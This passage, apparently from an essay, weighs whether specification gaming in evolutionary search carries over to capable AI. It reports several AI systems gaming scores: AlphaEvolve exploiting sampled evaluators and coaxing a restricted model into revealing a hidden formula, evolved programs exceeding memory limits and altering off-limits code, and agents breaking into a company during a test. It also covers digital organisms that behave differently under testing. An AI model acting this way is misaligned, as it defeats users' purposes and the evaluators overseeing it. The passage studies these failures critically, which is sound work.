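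To predict results with this reading, one asks what the score rewards before asking what a sensible designer would do. Somebody who tried this could have guessed that the beetles might eat eggs and that Layzell's formula would reward amplifiers. It would not have helped with Thompson's circuit, because knowing that the score rewarded a clear difference between two tones doesn't reveal where in the silicon a timer might be.

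## Does a lesson from blind search carry over to more capable AI?

Bostrom's warning depends on the inference that if a weak search guided only by a score already returns solutions that defeat its user's purpose, a stronger search should return more of them, and more damaging ones. None of the experiments in his box could test this inference.

A stronger search may find new loopholes even after the user has closed every one that a weaker search found. Suppose a scoring formula has ten loopholes. A random candidate has a one in a thousand chance of hitting the most common, one in ten thousand of hitting the next, and so on down to one in a trillion. A search that tries a million candidates will almost certainly hit the three most common and has a 63% chance of hitting the fourth. Suppose it hits all four, and the user closes them and decides that the formula is sound. A later search that tries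 a billion candidates will almost certainly hit the fifth and sixth loopholes and has a 63% chance of hitting the seventh.

This assumes that the rarer loopholes exist. If the formula had only four loopholes, even the strongest search could not exploit it now. The calculation also leaves out damage, which depends on what the system can affect. With a faster computer, Layzell's program could have tried many more circuits, but none of them could have done much beyond his workbench. The inference therefore needs evidence that stronger searches find more loopholes, and separate evidence that the results do more damage.

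### The missing denominator

People repeat stories about searches that went strangely wrong and forget the runs that went to plan. Lehman and colleagues picked their anecdotes from 90 submissions, and nobody knows how many runs those 90 stories came from. The failure rate would be about one in ten if there were 900 runs, but about one in ten thousand if there were 900,000.

The collection also describes why surprises go underreported. They often got in the way of a researcher's question, so the researcher fixed the bug and moved on. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective to report, and journals expect a paper to describe the final experiment as if it were the only one. The published literature therefore probably contains too few of these cases, even though the anecdotes include too many striking ones. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how often surprises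 happen. They call the gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners", but this is an informed guess about surprises and doesn't show how often the gap occurs in searches generally.

The stories are more useful for what happened after somebody noticed the problem.

| What the user wanted | What earned points | What evolved | What fixed it |
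|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, stiff bodies that fell over | Letting each body settle before scoring it |
| A repaired program | Output that matched a target stored in files | A program that deleted the target files, which gave every candidate full marks | A better score, or a ban on certain behaviour |
| A repaired program that did not hog the processor | Passing the tests within a limit on processor time | Programs that slept for ever | A better score, or a ban on certain behaviour |
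| Networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Eating food and refusing poison | Networks that ignored the food and simply alternated | Presenting food and poison in random order |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physicists' model | All the atoms at a single point | Nothing, since the patched model had another flaw and the physicists gave up |

All five cases show that search takes its objective literally, but none shows that search is powerful. In four of them, people saw that the result was useless and found a remedy. Lehman and colleagues add that experienced researchers get better at anticipating these failures, though they can still miss them in a new simulation. Only the carbon case resembles the calculation with ten loopholes, because closing one loophole led straight to another.

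The collection can't show that such failures are typical, because it consists of memorable cases. That is a weaker objection to the inference about stronger search, which requires only that some loopholes remain after people have closed the ones they know about. But the collection can't establish that inference either, because it doesn't compare weak and strong searches on the same problem.

### Tricks that work in only one place

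Some evolved solutions depend on accidental features of their surroundings, as Bird and Layzell's radio depended on a nearby computer. Such tricks might disappear outside the laboratory, and attempts to repeat Thompson's work offer some evidence on whether they would.

For about two decades after Xilinx stopped making his chip, hardly anyone could try, because manufacturers kept secret how the bits loaded onto newer chips controlled the circuits. Engineers eventually worked this out for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve circuits without a clock.

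They first built an oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. A human design without a clock can therefore also vary from chip to chip, but this one worked on all four.

They then evolved a pulse oscillator, one of Thompson's earlier tasks, with the score

fitness = 1 / |f − n|

where *f* is the target frequency and *n* the number of pulses counted in one second. A circuit that missed the target by four pulses scored 0.25, and one that missed by a single pulse scored 1. The best circuit after 100 generations reached the top score, but on an oscilloscope its output looked odd. The voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and repeated measurements of its frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second may be too short a test to enforce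 a steady rhythm. The formula counted pulses without checking their spacing, so this is a small new example of literal-mindedness.

When they loaded the evolved circuit onto three other chips, two gave no measurable output. The third produced a stronger signal, but at a different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7°C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it warmed up.

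These failures are much worse than the 7% loss that Thompson measured when he moved his tone discriminator to another part of the same chip. They don't show that his circuit would have stopped working on a different chip, since the task and the hardware were different and the new oscillator was unstable to begin with.

A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a successful repeat of the tone discriminator experiment itself, also on the iCE40. The new set-up could load over 130 times as many designs per second as earlier ones. The result shows that evolutionary search is powerful enough to solve the two-tone problem on more than one kind of chip, so the original success did not depend on something peculiar to the Xilinx hardware.

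The oscillator was fragile because Whitley and colleagues scored each circuit on one chip at room temperature, and the score did not reward working on other chips or at other temperatures. The program that deleted the target files was not fragile in this way. It exploited a loophole in the wording of the test, so the same trick would work on any computer that ran that test.

The objection therefore holds for tricks that rely on stray capacitance or a particular room, since testing under more varied conditions would remove many of them. It is weak against tricks that exploit a badly written score, because those that work in every condition would survive the testing. Fragile tricks can also be dangerous. If a circuit passes every test in a warm laboratory, somebody may put it into a medical device, where it might fail at a different temperature.

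### Would a system that understood the request behave differently?

Thompson's program had no concept of a tone. Current AI models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and they can often explain what a person meant by a badly worded request. If unintended solutions come from ignorance of what people want, they should become rarer as machines learn more about people. Hibbard made a version of this objection to Yudkowsky in 2006.

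The usual reply is that understanding an intention is different from being selected to follow it. A case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues shows how selection can favour the wrong behaviour in a system that understands nothing. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose copying speed never improved. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant separately and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

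He changed the inputs to match those in the main population. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by following each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

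The digital organisms didn't know they were being tested. Those that happened to behave differently in the test left more descendants. A system that understood the test could produce this behaviour much more easily, and would still benefit from doing so. But understanding also makes the intended solution easier to find. If a system can do the job properly with little extra effort, an ordinary score may reward it for that. Which effect is larger will depend on the task and the score, and an experiment on simple digital organisms can't settle it.

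Another objection is that evolution may not resemble AI training closely enough to teach us anything about it. In natural evolution, selection acts on genes, the genes build a brain, and the brain then learns for decades from experiences that had no part in selecting those genes. AI training changes the network that produces the behaviour, usually by calculating which small adjustments would improve the score. This difference is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about AI from the human taste for sweets, as a reader might from Yudkowsky's 2007 essays. The objection is weaker against lessons from the circuits, because the Sussex programs, like AI training, scored the desired behaviour directly. In both processes, a measured result determines which changes are kept. Finer feedback makes a system fit that measure more closely, but it can't supply a requirement that the measure leaves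 out.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that surprising creativity is a general feature of complex learning systems, which researchers happened to document first in evolutionary computation. Their 26 anecdotes, including 16 new first-hand accounts, represent the work of more than 100 researchers. The collection mostly excludes tests staged to see whether a model would blackmail or deceive somebody. This makes it more relevant here, because the surprises generally arose while people were working on something else.

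One of the anecdotes concerns AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, where players learn never to make that kind of move. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals now consider such moves reasonable. The anecdote is strong evidence of unpredictability and the power of search, but not of literal-mindedness, since DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win.

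Dharna and colleagues also argue that today's large models have not removed the older failures and can "supercharge" them. These models first learn from internet data, and developers then use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. They think reinforcement learning finds both brilliant moves and exploits, because it rewards high scores whether or not a human would have approved of the method. But their evidence is again a set of chosen cases, and it isn't independent of the 2018 collection. They call their paper a sequel to that collection, and two of the collection's organisers, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, worked on both.

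### Evolution guided by a language model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, offers a more direct comparison because it keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces blind mutation with changes written by a language model. The model reads some of the better programs in the population, along with advice from the user, and writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, then runs and scores each new program. The model can understand the request when it proposes a change, but the change survives only if it scores well.

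Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. One task was to place as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. The previous record was 110 points, and the researchers who set the task had guessed from smaller grids that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. Given some advice about the likely symmetry of the answer, AlphaEvolve placed 112 points in a few days.

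This is better evidence of the power of search than either Sussex circuit, though the search was not blind. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve does best at finding answers that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They doubt that it suits problems that need a deep new idea.

They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in what an evaluator checked. An evaluator often can't check a condition everywhere, so it checks a sample of points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests only 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven of those points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes.

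Another loophole appeared in a guessing game, where AlphaEvolve had to evolve a program that identified hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It could spend one unit to learn the function's value at a point, or ten units to question a cheap language model that had been given the answer. The researchers had instructed this model to answer only simple questions and never to reveal the function completely. At first the evolved programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs used wordings that made the model begin its reply by stating the formula, and after that the best programs improved by getting better at tricking it. The researchers then restricted the model to answering yes or no.

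Both cases show that a search much stronger than Layzell's can still meet the stated goal while missing the user's purpose, even when the search includes a language model. Neither case shows that the model understood the purpose and ignored it.

Another of the 67 problems comes closer to testing that. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* by *n* grid while leaving exactly one bare square in each row and column. An easy method uses 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for the Olympiad's 2025 by 2025 grid. When *n* is a perfect square, as 2025 is, the best answer is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, or 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find a method that worked for every *n*, but scored it only on perfect squares. It found the optimal answer for all the perfect squares, but its results for other numbers were uneven.

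The language model was given the full request, and the result matched the narrower score. This fits the reply to Hibbard's objection well. But the general problem may be harder, and AlphaEvolve may have been unable to solve it. Georgiev and colleagues propose a follow-up that scores AlphaEvolve on every *n*. If it then found the general method quickly, the narrower score would be the more likely cause of the original result.

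The written request did matter in other experiments. On a problem about certain sets of points, AlphaEvolve did poorly until the researchers mentioned that a much smaller set was possible. Then it immediately found sets close to that size. Instructions can change which ideas a model proposes, and so improve the candidates being scored. An instruction that the score doesn't enforce may still have some effect, but the user can't rely on it.

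Sometimes the model never receives the instruction. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar search for programs that decide which parts of a long text a language model should keep in memory. The evaluator did not check that programs stayed within their memory limit, and some evolved programs gained an advantage by exceeding it. Another program earned a high score after the model changed code that was supposed to be off limits. The standard prompt asked the model to improve the program but did not specify which parts to leave alone. An engineer might have asked before changing those parts, but this failure is poor evidence that a model will disregard a rule it knows.

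### How often, and how bad?

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. It describes frequent reward hacking, in which the system raised its score without making progress on the task. One user reported that the system had created its own kind of list and redefined "length". Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". These hacks satisfied the scoring rule literally, in ways that were hard to foresee.

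The study gives no rate, but it answers the complaint about memorable cases better than either collection of anecdotes. It followed a fixed group of users over a fixed period, and the failure turned up regularly in their ordinary work. Those users also published several papers based on their findings, so reward hacking didn't make the system useless.

None of this measures whether stronger searches cheat more. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with a much cheaper one, but they measured progress and did not count exploits. On one problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to make the same progress, and on a harder one it never found the most elaborate constructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* suggests that hacks can be especially ingenious when a language model writes the mutations. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't include the same experiments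 with random mutations for comparison.

The consequences in these studies were mild. Mathematicians lost some time, corrected the evaluator and started again. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes for safety research. Probes are small classifiers that read an AI model's internal activity. The researchers encountered unintentional reward hacking, and the evolved programs improved less on the final tests than earlier scores had suggested. If a failure like this went unnoticed, the consequences could be more serious, because people might rely on a probe that worked less well than it seemed to. In a more serious case, agents broke into an outside company during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that these agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

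### Using one model to check another

If a language model can understand what a user wants, the user can build that understanding into the selection process. AlphaEvolve's interface does some of this before the search begins, by having another model check the proposed experiment for common loopholes against a list the developers compiled from earlier failures. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, this worked against familiar problems, but new hacks still commonly emerged during the search.

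*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system called Vesper that also checks candidates during the search. After a program passes its evaluation, a separate AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. Programs that fail this check can't become parents. This matters because one program that exploits the test can take over an evolutionary search. Suppose nine valid programs score 100 each and one that exploits the test scores 10,000. On a roulette wheel like the one in the five-bit example, the high scorer gets 92% of the slots, and most of the next generation inherits its exploit.

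Both checks address Hibbard's point fairly directly, since they let a machine's understanding of the task affect which candidates survive, but they work only as well as the checker does. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes another search of this kind, whose users must still design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand, with particular care for unusual cases.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains a further difficulty with evaluators that are themselves trained on examples. Such an evaluator is reliable for outputs similar to its training examples. As training improves the system's score, the system's outputs drift away from those examples, and the evaluator has to judge cases unlike those it was trained on. This is a reason to expect stronger optimisation to produce more exploits, even if the task itself is no more dangerous. Developers can collect fresh judgements on the new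 outputs, or keep the evaluator up to date by training it and the system against each other. The survey warns that this second approach may also fail, if the pair settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.
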